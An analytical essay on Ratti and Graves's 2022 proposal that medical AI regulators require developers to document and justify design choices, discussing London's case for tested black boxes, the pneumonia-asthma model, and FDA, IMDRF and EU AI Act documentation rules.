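# Ratti and Graves on explaining how medical AI is built: the 2022 proposal and its reception

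## The argument Ratti and Graves answer: accuracy without explanation

*Explainable machine learning practices* is an article on regulating medical artificial intelligence by Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher of science and technology, and Mark Graves, a computer scientist by training. The journal *AI and Ethics* published it online on 15 February 2022. Ratti and Graves argue that a regulator cannot judge a medical AI tool reliable from its test scores alone. They say developers must also document the choices they made in building the tool and give their reasons, including the values behind those reasons.

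Ratti and Graves reach this thesis by replying to Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. London argued in 2019 that medicine can use AI tools whose workings nobody can explain, provided the tools have passed rigorous tests. Ratti and Graves accept much of his argument.

### Models that nobody can read

A machine learning (ML) tool is software that developers fit to data instead of programming rule by rule. To build one that detects diabetic eye disease, for instance, they collect photographs of retinas that specialists have labelled as diseased or healthy. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical model until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then run the model on labelled photographs it was not trained on and count its mistakes.

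Many of the most accurate models are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple connected units. Their developers know the network's layout and training procedure but usually cannot say how the trained network gets from a particular photograph to a particular output. This is called algorithmic opacity. Such a network captures regularities in the data, whatever their cause, without starting from a theory of the disease. London mentions a model that associated a negative cocaine test with a higher chance of returning to hospital. Knowing that the model relies on this association does not help a doctor work out how to keep the patient well.

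Explainable AI (XAI) techniques try to show how a model reached its outputs. Boris Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, distinguish these techniques from interpretable models, which are simple enough to read directly. An XAI technique typically fits a second, readable function that approximates the opaque model. The opaque model still makes the decisions, so the explanation can be wrong about how it works.

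### London's case for tested black boxes

London begins with why people want explanations. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will carry its load, and outsiders can use the explanation to hold the engineer to account. Engineers can do this because they know the relevant causes almost completely. London argues that doctors mostly lack such knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being certain why it works. When a patient differs from the people in the clinical trials, the doctor adjusts the treatment using judgement that colleagues often cannot inspect and might not share.

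Ordinary medical decisions thus often have the same three features that critics complain about in ML: they are atheoretical (no established theory backs them), associationist (they rest on correlations) and opaque.

London also argues that explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer recurs implied that removing more tissue would help. It took a series of trials to show that the theory was false. Researchers expected high-dose vitamins to protect people at risk of lung cancer, but one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A stopped early because the people taking them developed more cancer and died at a higher rate. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although each had some rationale. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this patchy, a careful test of whether something works deserves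 more confidence than an account of why it should.

A hospital that picks a less accurate model because people can read it is therefore accepting more missed diagnoses and needless follow-up tests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of a compensating benefit. Readable models also carry a risk, because a doctor who sees an association may mistake it for a cause and act on it.

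London argues that developers should validate a tool on several data sets that reflect the variety of real settings, and look for the conditions under which it stops being accurate. Before deployment, they should compare it with standard care in prospective trials that measure outcomes patients care about, and they should keep auditing it afterwards. London also wants regulators to confine each tool to the specific tasks for which it has passed these tests, much as they approve a drug for stated conditions.

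This argument is a persuasive objection to a general rule that medical AI must be explainable, but a less persuasive reason to stop looking for explanations. Doctors put up with ignorance about how lithium works because they have no choice, and they might still benefit from knowing more.

### The pneumonia models

The standard example on the other side comes from an American project of the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the remaining 4,352. The models' error rates were all within 1% of one another. Among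 the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, fewer than 1.5% had died.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) includes the asthma story. Its lead author, Rich Caruana, had worked on the project. The paper reports accuracy as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). On one of the project's data sets, neural networks reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. On the 14,199 patients, the neural networks led by only about 0.02.

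The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they treated these patients aggressively, often sending them straight to intensive care. Patients with asthma probably also watched their breathing more closely and sought help sooner.

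To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 200 of 1,000 such patients would die at home, but only 50 die after intensive care. The hospital database records the 50 deaths, so a model fitted to it gives these patients a 5% risk, well below the 11% average. If a hospital sends them home because of that figure, they lose the intensive care that kept their risk low.

Caruana and colleagues list several ways to fix the asthma problem without abandoning the neural networks, such as dropping the asthma variable or retraining without the asthma patients. But the team worried about errors it had not found. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive especially aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The team therefore decided to go forward only with models it could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had picked up the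 asthma pattern too, but it could be corrected by changing a single weight.

London writes that the neural network ranked asthma patients as lower-risk, and Ratti and Graves describe the case in much the same way. But people saw this error in the rule learner's readable model. The team then inferred, with good reason, that the more powerful network must have found the same pattern in the data.

London presents the case as one in which researchers preferred less accurate models, which is true of the decision in the 1990s. In 2015, however, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients using a newer kind of readable model that adds up separate curves for each variable and for selected pairs of variables. It scored 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar, previously unnoticed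 patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and an expert could delete or redraw any of these curves by hand. The comparison did not include a newly trained neural network, but Caruana says the readable model matches the best of the old ones, so choosing it would sacrifice little accuracy, at least on these data.

### One set of facts, two morals

London thinks the example has been misread. Calling the model biased assumes that it should estimate a patient's risk of death before any treatment. Developers cannot estimate that risk from working hospitals' data, because everyone in the database received some level of care. The low score for asthma is actuarially correct as an estimate of the risk of death under standard practice, and a hospital could use such scores to find patients who might need more than standard practice. London concludes that developers should work out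 what judgements a data set can support, test the tool on exactly those, and restrict it to them.

Caruana agrees with much of this. He wrote in 2017 that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the asthma effect left in, whereas a hospital deciding whom to admit would need it removed. He repeated in his 2022 slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the unrepaired model is correct for actuarial use. But he thinks the case shows that people must be able to see what a model has learned, because otherwise they cannot tell which uses it suits.

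So the disagreement is about how anyone would find the mistake. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed it. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same care, so the asthma pattern improved the model's score, and correcting it would probably have lowered the score slightly. London's prospective trials are a better test, because there the tool would change who goes home. But if asthma patients were a small share of the trial, gains among other patients could hide the asthma deaths in the average unless somebody looked at asthma patients separately. Data collected in advance could settle the matter, but Caruana notes in another 2017 talk that collecting them for asthma would be unethical.

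The trouble was also foreseeable because the database covered only hospital patients. Cooper and colleagues pointed this out in 1997 and acknowledged that, to use the data for admission decisions, they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma patients. Cooper and colleagues judged it unethical to assign patients to home or hospital at random, and instead suggested a trial in which some doctors had the tool and others did not. A later study by much of the same team, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), drew on 2,287 patients, including people treated outside hospital, and counted severe complications and certain intensive care admissions as bad outcomes alongside death.

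### A doctor's question and a regulator's

One of Ratti and Graves's two replies to London is that he solved a different problem from the one he set out to solve. He presents testing as an answer to how doctors can trust opaque tools, but says little about who should check the tests. A single doctor can't examine validation studies from several hospitals for every tool on the ward. London ends by calling for "regulatory practices" that limit tools to validated tasks. Ratti and Graves conclude that his proposal is really about how a regulator should establish reliability, by which they mean that a tool consistently fulfills its intended purpose in its intended setting.

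The practical point is surely right, and the distinction is useful. Trust is an attitude of the person using the tool, and a doctor may distrust a reliable tool or rely on a bad one. But the reply proves less than it seems to. Doctors prescribe drugs whose trials they have never read, largely because a regulator has read them. If the same arrangement worked for ML tools, answering the regulator's question would do much to answer the doctor's. Ratti and Graves allow for this when they write, in the body of the article, that London's solution does not "necessarily" address trust.

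They also set the doctor's question aside. In a footnote they say they are agnostic about algorithmic opacity and trust, although in their conclusion they call worries about such opacity in medicine "more than justified". Others have kept debating the question. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in the same journal as London's essay, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but no equally compelling case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

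### Drugs and instruments

In their other reply, Ratti and Graves reject the comparison with drugs. They observe that doctors treat patients directly with drugs but use ML tools to assist their own work, as they use a stethoscope or a brain scanner. An ML tool is a device designed for a purpose. To show that it is the right device, its makers must show that it achieves that purpose, as London requires, and also how its design and training help it do so. The US Food and Drug Administration had already suggested something similar in its 2019 discussion paper on ML devices.

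The contrast between treating and assisting is not enough to support this conclusion alone. Some ML tools diagnose without a clinician, and London cites a trial of one that detects diabetic eye disease. A regulator could in principle approve a stethoscope on performance alone, while drug regulators do inspect how companies manufacture drugs. It is also unclear whether London was comparing ML tools with drugs themselves. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) later concluded in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* that he meant to compare the methods for testing each, and on that reading the difference between a pill and an instrument matters much less.

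The pneumonia case offers a better argument for the reply. Choices about data and about what to predict determine what an ML tool's score means. In that case, "low risk" meant low risk for patients who receive the usual hospital care. A regulator could not have learned this from any accuracy figure, because recognizing it required knowing where the records came from.

London had already said part of this. He asks for "data sets and analytical approaches" that match the decisions they are meant to support, a passage that Ratti and Graves quote in a footnote, and his whole treatment of the asthma case depends on how the data arose. Nobody could check for such a match without knowing something about how the developers built the tool. The two sides are therefore close on data and intended use, and Ratti and Graves are right to say they are developing London's position. But London does not ask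 developers to record why they chose one type of model over another, or why they accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases. He also does not treat such choices as value judgements that a regulator should see. Ratti and Graves add that demand, and the comparison with stethoscopes does not justify it.

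## What a regulator needs explained

Ratti and Graves develop their proposal from a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale in America. The paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, had a narrower aim than theirs. In it, the FDA set out its ideas for handling medical software that keeps learning after release and asked the public to comment. The FDA stressed that the paper was not even draft guidance, but Ratti and Graves found in it the start of an answer to their own question of what a regulator should look at besides test results.

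### Software that changes after approval

The discussion paper covers software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. A phone app that examines photographs of moles is SaMD, while the software inside a pacemaker is not. The FDA's existing rules do not suit software that changes continually, because a manufacturer generally has to apply for review again after significantly changing the software's performance or intended use.

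The FDA distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm goes on learning, so the same scan might get different answers in March and June. Ratti and Graves call adaptive algorithms "unlocked", a word they credit to the FDA, and write as if changing during use were normal for ML tools. But the FDA reported that the AI software it had cleared so far was typically locked. Even a neural network can be locked, if its developers freeze its parameters before they sell it. This arguably helps Ratti and Graves, because the choices that determine what a locked tool does all come before approval.

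The FDA proposed a "total product lifecycle" approach to adaptive software, in which it would oversee a tool from development through review to everyday use. A manufacturer could submit a plan for future changes with its first application. One part would list the changes the manufacturer expected to make. The other, the algorithm change protocol, would set out step by step how it would manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and send out updates to make those changes safely.

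One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an alarm for intensive care. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If retraining achieves this and tests on a separate data set confirm it, the manufacturer can release the new version without further review. But suppose the retrained software can also detect trouble 15 minutes before it starts, and the manufacturer wants to sell it as a predictor. The plan did not cover that claim, so the FDA may want to review a new plan first. Ratti and Graves draw the general lesson that what a tool does can change, as long as its purpose stays the same and its developers follow good practice.

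The FDA's name for good practice was "good machine learning practices" (GMLP), which it described as similar to good software engineering. It gave four examples:

- the available data are relevant to the clinical problem and to current clinical practice;
- developers collect data consistently and in a way that suits the intended use;
- they keep training, tuning and test data appropriately separate;
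- users get a suitably clear account of the algorithm and its output.

It then asked readers what else belonged on the list. Ratti and Graves fairly complain that this leaves GMLP "largely unspecified". To fill the gap, they read the headings of the change protocol as a guide to a tool's initial development, which is sensible because training and retraining involve much the same choices. They also want developers to show that their design is the best of the current alternatives for its intended use.

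That second step goes well beyond the FDA's paper. Ratti and Graves think the FDA left GMLP vague because developers are responsible for showing that a design works. A simpler explanation is that the FDA had not made up its mind and was asking for advice. The FDA explicitly requested a rationale only for later modifications, which manufacturers would have to explain in updated labelling. "Best of the alternatives" is also a tougher standard than the "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" that the FDA wanted to preserve, because a tool can be safe and effective even if a better design exists.

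### Effects and purposes

Ratti and Graves borrow from the philosophy of functions to work out what a justified design would look like. Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. The heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump blood. The heart also makes a noise, but an explanation of circulation can leave the noise out because it does not help circulate blood.

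Dingmar van Eck, a philosopher who studies explanation in engineering, distinguishes three kinds of function that a tool can have. Ratti and Graves illustrate them with an electric screwdriver:

- **Behaviour function:** the physical behaviour that the designer wants. The screwdriver converts flows of materials, energy and signals.
- **Effect function:** the useful result of that behaviour. The screwdriver tightens or loosens screws.
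- **Purpose function:** what people want to achieve in the world with that effect. Someone wants to tighten or loosen the screws of a specific object in a particular setting.

Ratti and Graves's example of a gaming computer separates effect from purpose better than their screwdriver example, which hardly separates them. The computer's purpose is to play games, and the effect that serves it is excellent graphics. The designer picks a certain processor because it is the best one available for graphics. A parts list would include the same processor, but not the reason for choosing it or the purpose of the graphics.

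Ratti and Graves leave behaviour functions aside because for software these mostly concern the underlying hardware, though they note that hardware affects whether others can reproduce ML results. The effect of a medical tool might be a risk score, and its purpose might be to give intensive care to the patients who need it most. They test the effect by the FDA's standards for clinical evaluation: the output must have a real association with the medical condition, the software must process its inputs correctly, and the output must work for the intended patients in actual care. The regulator then has to decide whether the effect makes the purpose possible.

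This is a lot of vocabulary for a fairly simple but good point. Software can fail because it calculates a score badly, or because even a well-calculated score doesn't help with the decision it was meant for.

### Three ways to show that a tool serves its purpose

Ratti and Graves consider three positions on what a regulator needs in order to make this judgement.

Under option A, developers explain how the trained model gets from its inputs to its outputs, and the regulator checks whether it does so sensibly. Ratti and Graves expect this option to appeal to supporters of explainable AI (XAI).

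Option B is to measure only performance, a position that Ratti and Graves say partly overlaps with London's. The usual measures assess discrimination or calibration. Discrimination is how well a tool separates patients who have a condition from those who do not. Calibration is how closely its predicted risks match what happens, so that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about ten turn out to have the condition. Ratti and Graves mistakenly give sensitivity and specificity as typical measures of calibration. Both measure discrimination, since sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a tool flags and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears.

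Ratti and Graves defend option C, in which developers explain how they built the tool. Developers would describe the development process and give their reasons for the fundamental choices. A choice is fundamental if it makes a difference to the tool's effect and, through that, to its purpose. Ratti and Graves think a description alone would read like a neutral recipe and hide that the developers could have chosen otherwise.

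Option C includes the performance tests of option B, so the two disagree only about whether tests leave anything out. The FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), has since given a reason to think that they can. A model may learn from an irrelevant feature that accompanies the disease in the training data. One of the FDA's examples is a ruler in clinical photographs of melanoma. If the test photographs have the same feature, the model will get the right answers for the wrong reason and score well. To have a chance of suspecting this, a reviewer needs to know more than the score, such as how the photographs were taken.

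The word "fundamental" creates a difficulty, though. Developers have to explain the choices that make a difference, so they first have to know which ones do. A team that has not noticed a problem with its data may not realise there was a choice to explain.

### How the asthma fault came to light

Ratti and Graves apply option C to the pneumonia models, which rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them so aggressively. They describe the tool's effect in two slightly different ways, first as providing a risk score and, a few sentences later, as providing a score "independently of current medical practice". The model achieved the first effect but not the second, and it did not serve its purpose under either description. Both descriptions lead to the diagnosis that the training data did not suit the purpose.

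Accuracy figures would not have exposed this. In the invented example from the previous section, the model gives asthma patients a 5% risk of death, and 5% of them die under hospital care. The model is perfectly calibrated for these patients but would be dangerous if a hospital used it to send them home.

Doctors found the problem by recognising it in a rule from the team's readable model, which is much closer to option A. This contradicts Ratti and Graves's stronger claim that documenting the building process, and giving reasons for the choices behind it, is "the only way to find out about this problem".

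Full documentation of the project, including the source of the records and the hospital's plans for the predictions, would have allowed a careful reviewer at the regulator to conclude that the model would underestimate the danger for any group that doctors treated with unusual urgency. Cooper and colleagues recognized this general limitation in 1997 just from knowing where their data came from. But the documentation would not have shown that asthma patients were one of these groups. To learn that, someone had to look inside a model, study the outcomes of asthma patients separately, or already know how doctors treat them.

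Reading the model was not enough either, because a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death could reflect a coding error, a surprising biological fact or the effect of treatment. The doctors could tell which was likely because they knew how the hospital patients had been treated. The case still supports a weaker claim, that reviewers need to know how the data came about to recognise such a pattern as a fault. They can also use that knowledge to work out what kind of fault to look for. This is a good argument for documenting data and intended use, but it gives much less support to the idea that a regulator needs to know why a team preferred one type of model to another.

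The case also gives some support to the demand for reasons. The first item on the FDA's 2019 list is that data should be relevant to the clinical problem and to current clinical practice. The pneumonia records were misleading precisely because they reflected current practice so faithfully. A developer could honestly have recorded that they met the part of the requirement about current practice. It would have been harder to explain why deaths under hospital care are a good guide to who can safely stay at home. A developer might still have offered a plausible but wrong answer, so the method depends on reviewers who know enough to object.

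### Whether regulators also need explainable AI

If reading a model can reveal things that documentation misses, a regulator may want option A as well as option C. Ratti and Graves never settle this. In the body of the article, they say people have overemphasised the importance of XAI, and they title one section "Explainable AI without XAI". The footnote where they declare themselves agnostic is at least compatible with that view. But in the conclusion they side with the critics of opaque algorithms against London, and say that explaining development is not an alternative to explaining the algorithm. They leave the connection between the two kinds of opacity to future work.

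On the most charitable reading, Ratti and Graves take no side on whether XAI works but agree that it addresses a real problem. Even so, a regulator would need to know whether good documentation could make up for an unreadable model, and their article doesn't answer that question.

More recent work suggests that it could do so only in part. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, use the term "training opacity" for the fact that even experts cannot say how the training data led to a model's particular numbers. Ratti and Graves are concerned with a different opacity, in which outsiders cannot see which choices developers made or why. Developers could document every choice and still be unable to tell what the model had learned. Hatherley and colleagues think no single method will solve the black box problem, so they suggest combining XAI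 with "institutional explanations", which include information about design decisions and efforts to avoid bias. They aim to help clinicians justify their decisions, but the combination would suit a regulator too. In the pneumonia case, people needed both the readable rule and an explanation of how the data came about.

### What regulators ask for now

Regulators had begun to ask for reasons before Ratti and Graves's article appeared. On 27 October 2021, nearly four months earlier, the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published ten principles, available in Britain as the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). In the second principle, they ask for a design process that can capture and communicate decisions "and rationale". Ratti and Graves do not mention these principles, so their description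 of GMLP as unspecified was already a little out of date. It was still mostly accurate, because each principle is a short paragraph and the regulators did not specify which decisions need a rationale or how good it has to be.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators try to align their rules, adopted its own version in January 2025. Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, call the two sets "practically identical". One relevant change is that in the IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), the regulators ask developers to document, with reference to the device's intended use, why they chose their reference standard, which is whatever they treat as the correct answer when they train or test a model. For a pneumonia model, this would mean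 explaining why recorded hospital deaths are the right standard for deciding who can go home, which is close to the question that would have exposed the asthma problem. The IMDRF has since drafted *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a longer document on managing AI devices throughout their life, with an appendix that matches the principles to stages of the life cycle.

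According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, the FDA said little before 2025 about what an application for a new AI device should contain, and its lengthy requests for further information surprised manufacturers. Researchers had not agreed on the best way to document medical AI either, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence Model Documentation in Translational Science* (Brereton, Malik and colleagues, 2023).

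The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is much more detailed, and the thinking behind it is close to option C. The FDA reasons that in an AI device "the model is part of the mechanism of action", so its reviewers need to understand how the developers handled the data. It mostly asks manufacturers for a record of where and when they collected data, how they cleaned them, who labelled them and how they trained the model. The description should be detailed enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model.

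At some points the FDA also wants reasons. Manufacturers should:

- explain why an existing database was appropriate, if they used one;
- justify differences between the training data and the validation data;
- justify using data that lack relevant patient characteristics;
- explain why their validation data provide a robust external test.

The reasons the FDA asks for nearly all concern data and testing. For the model itself, it mostly wants a description of the architecture, features and settings. It does ask how developers determined any threshold, such as the risk score at which an alarm sounds. But a developer could answer by naming a statistical procedure, without saying why the resulting balance between false alarms and missed cases was acceptable. Ratti and Graves want developers to make that judgement explicit.

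None of this binds manufacturers. The FDA marks the document "not for implementation", and even the final version will contain only recommendations. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had not finalised it by October 2026, but had made doing so a top priority for the following 12 months.

The 2019 idea of agreeing on changes in advance is now final FDA guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, these plans record which modifications a manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. On generative AI, the FDA (2026) has so far published only a discussion paper, in August, asking for views on matters such as risk assessment and monitoring. The agency plans to draft guidance next.

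The European Union comes closest to option C, and its requirements will be law. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists the technical documentation that providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare. These systems include AI medical devices that need certification by an outside body. Providers must describe the key design choices, together with "the rationale and assumptions made", and state what they designed the system to optimise. They must also describe the trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's other requirements and explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. The Act therefore requires reasons about the model as well as the data, although providers do not have to identify the values behind those reasons.

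An amendment to the Act has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, including medical devices.

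## Six stages of development and the values in each

Ratti and Graves want developers to add reasons, which they call a motivation, to the description of how they built a tool.

Ratti's *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026) gives a case from genomics in which a description leaves out the reason for a choice. In 2002 two researchers published a model for finding the places in DNA where cells start to copy a gene. They reported discarding the examples from human chromosome 22 but, according to Ratti, did not explain why. Readers can't tell whether the researchers were saving that chromosome for testing, which would be good practice, or distrusted the data, which would worry anyone relying on the rest.

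### From choosing a problem to designing a screen

Ratti and Graves divide development into six stages, adapted from a 2019 guide to medical ML by Chen, Liu and Peng. They add a separate stage for data preparation because they think the guide covers it too briefly. The IMDRF's 2026 draft follows a similar order, but it has no separate step for preparing data and splits the period after release into deployment, monitoring and an evaluation of real-world performance.

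The table gives one choice for each stage. Ratti and Graves write out few actual reasons, so those in the last column are illustrations.

| Stage | A typical choice | Values in play | What a reason might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem selection | Whether software that reads health records should collect existing diagnoses or find undiagnosed patients | Fit with clinical needs, coherence | Doctors already know the recorded diagnoses, and the hospital wants to find the people they missed |
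| Data acquisition | Whether to oversample patients with a rare disease | Data availability, representativeness, privacy | An ordinary sample has too few cases for the model to learn from |
| Data preparation | How poor a scanned record must be before the team discards it | Data quality, inclusiveness | A stricter limit would remove most patients from poorer districts |
| Model development | Whether to keep the default size of a neural network | Complexity, data availability, generality | Larger networks did no better on new patients |
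| Validation | Whether to reduce missed cases or false alarms | Performance, the harm each error does | Early treatment works and the follow-up test is cheap |
| Deployment and monitoring | How the screen presents a patient's risk | Usability, not misleading users | Doctors misread percentages in a trial of the screen, so it shows "3 in 100" |

The choice of problem affects most of what follows. Suppose a hospital wants software that finds diagnoses in its electronic records. If the aim is to collect diagnoses doctors have already made, a patient with an abnormal blood test and no recorded diagnosis is a negative example. If the aim is to find people whom doctors have missed, that patient may need the opposite label, even if the records and the kind of model are the same.

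For a rare disease, developers may need a much higher proportion of ill patients in the training data than in practice. If one patient in 1,000 has the disease, a model can be right 99.9% of the time by always answering no. Ratti and Graves want developers to explain the intended effect of such oversampling on the model, not just list the dataset. Regulators also need to know about oversampling because it distorts the model's scores unless developers correct for it. If half the patients in the training data are ill, a patient with a score of 50% may really have a risk of about 0.1%.

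Ratti and Graves's best example of a conflict between values concerns records from underserved areas. These may be scans that software has converted into text, with errors and large gaps. A team that discards them gets cleaner data but may produce a tool built for patients in wealthy areas. Ratti and Graves say that a team keeping the records would have to justify this by appealing to inclusiveness. That seems too narrow, because records from poorer areas also matter to the tool's accuracy if hospitals there are going to use it. Keeping bad records also does not ensure that the tool works for the patients in them, so the team would still have to test it on those patients separately.

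At the model stage, Ratti and Graves concentrate on hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose and training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a network. They want to know whether a setting was a convenient default or the result of substantial tuning with a specific aim. Developers can truthfully answer that they used the default, which may be perfectly good, but a regulator would learn more from hearing whether other settings changed the results. If they did not, the choice was not fundamental in Ratti and Graves's sense.

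Ratti and Graves worry that an interface can be easy to use and still mislead. For relative figures, they say the point of comparison should be the one users expect. If a screen shows that a patient has half the average risk, a doctor will assume that the average covers patients like those on the ward. But if the developers oversampled ill patients and took the average from their training data, half the average could still be a high risk.

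### Why they think values are unavoidable

Ratti and Graves follow the philosopher of science Ernan McMullin, who counts a characteristic as a value in something if it is "desirable for an entity of that kind". Performance-centered values are technical qualities that developers prefer, such as data quality or usability. Social, political and moral values concern whether the tool harms or benefits the people whose data it uses. Values are easy to find in ML under such a broad definition, since even wanting a tool to be accurate counts as one. Their more ambitious claim is that developers cannot settle their technical choices without value judgements.

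The argument starts with how scientists choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1970s that they look for qualities such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These criteria are imprecise and can conflict, as when the simpler theory is the less accurate one. Two competent scientists can therefore accept the same criteria and choose different theories. Kuhn concluded that the criteria act as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it. McMullin later made a similar argument.

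Moral and social values come in through inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Scientists always run this risk because evidence never quite proves a hypothesis. How much evidence they should demand depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. For example, it makes sense to demand stronger evidence that a food additive is harmless than that it improves the taste.

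Philosophers say that data underdetermine theories, meaning that more than one theory fits the data and something else has to settle the choice. Ratti and Graves then say that technical choices in ML are underdetermined too, so developers must also rely on values.

They support this step by citing Ratti's earlier chapter *Phronesis and Automated Science* (2020), which is about genomics and argues that computers cannot take over science because ML needs human judgement throughout. For example, software trained to find genes in human DNA will probably do less well on mouse DNA. It may still do well enough for the purpose, and no general rule determines how well is enough. Ratti thinks researchers decide such things by experience and educated intuition. This is good evidence that rules don't settle every decision. It is much weaker evidence that values settle the rest, a claim Ratti makes only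 in a footnote, because an experienced biologist may simply know more about mice.

Developers can also test many of their options. If they cannot decide between two sizes of network, they can train both and compare how well they perform on new patients. Testing will not settle every choice, but it will settle more than one would expect from the analogy with rival scientific theories.

### What follows from underdetermination

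Tom Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) examines a more developed version of the argument. It responds to the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, not to Ratti and Graves. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that any program that generalises from data needs assumptions the data cannot supply, and that nobody can cleanly separate the purely scientific assumptions from the social ones. One of her examples is Ambien, a sleeping pill that the FDA approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research showed that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have been taking. To keep things simple, researchers had used a male body as the standard for everyone.

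Sterkenburg agrees that learning from data requires further assumptions, but argues that developers may adopt an assumption because they have reason to think it true. Such a reason is epistemic, meaning that it concerns knowledge rather than social or practical goals. His example is a neural network from 1989 that read handwritten digits in American postcodes. Its designers knew that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts, and that a digit stays the same digit if it moves slightly. They built this knowledge into the network's structure, which ruled out many models that would have fitted the training images but failed on new ones. Much of the guidance that Johnson and others attribute to values came, in this case, from knowledge about images.

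The designers also needed a formula for measuring the network's errors during training. Their training method required a measure that varies smoothly, which a count of wrong answers does not, so they used the average squared error. Nothing they knew about digits singled out that formula as the best. Sterkenburg concludes that practical considerations such as computing convenience always enter the design of real learning algorithms. He leaves open whether to class these with social and ethical values.

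If he is right, Ratti and Graves can still claim that evidence alone does not settle every technical choice, but this underdetermination does not show that social values enter into every choice. Some technical choices would also look less arbitrary than Ratti and Graves suggest when they call performance-centered values "preferences". A regulator would still have reason to ask why a team used a certain kind of network for scans, and should expect an answer about how scans work, which the regulator can check.

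Sterkenburg deliberately concentrates on the learning algorithm and sets aside the selection of data and the decision that a finished model is good enough, though he doubts that these can be separated from the algorithm's design. He also leaves out inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest argument of this kind. Ratti and Graves rely on it most at the validation stage, where their case is much stronger.

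### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, with software that raises an alarm when a patient's risk score passes a threshold. The developers can choose between two thresholds.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity (share of ill patients flagged) | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 95% | 99% |
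| Ill patients found | 90 | 70 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 495 | 99 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | about 15% | about 41% |

Setting A finds 20 more ill patients but raises 396 more false alarms, which is 19.8 for each extra patient found. A is better only if missing a case is more than 19.8 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Counting mistakes would be a poor way to choose between the settings. Setting A makes 505 mistakes and Setting B makes 129, but software that never raised an alarm would make only 100. Counting mistakes this way treats a missed case as no worse than a false alarm, which is itself a judgement about harm and, for most serious diseases, a bad one. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* (2025) lists measures typically used for such software that also leave out risk.

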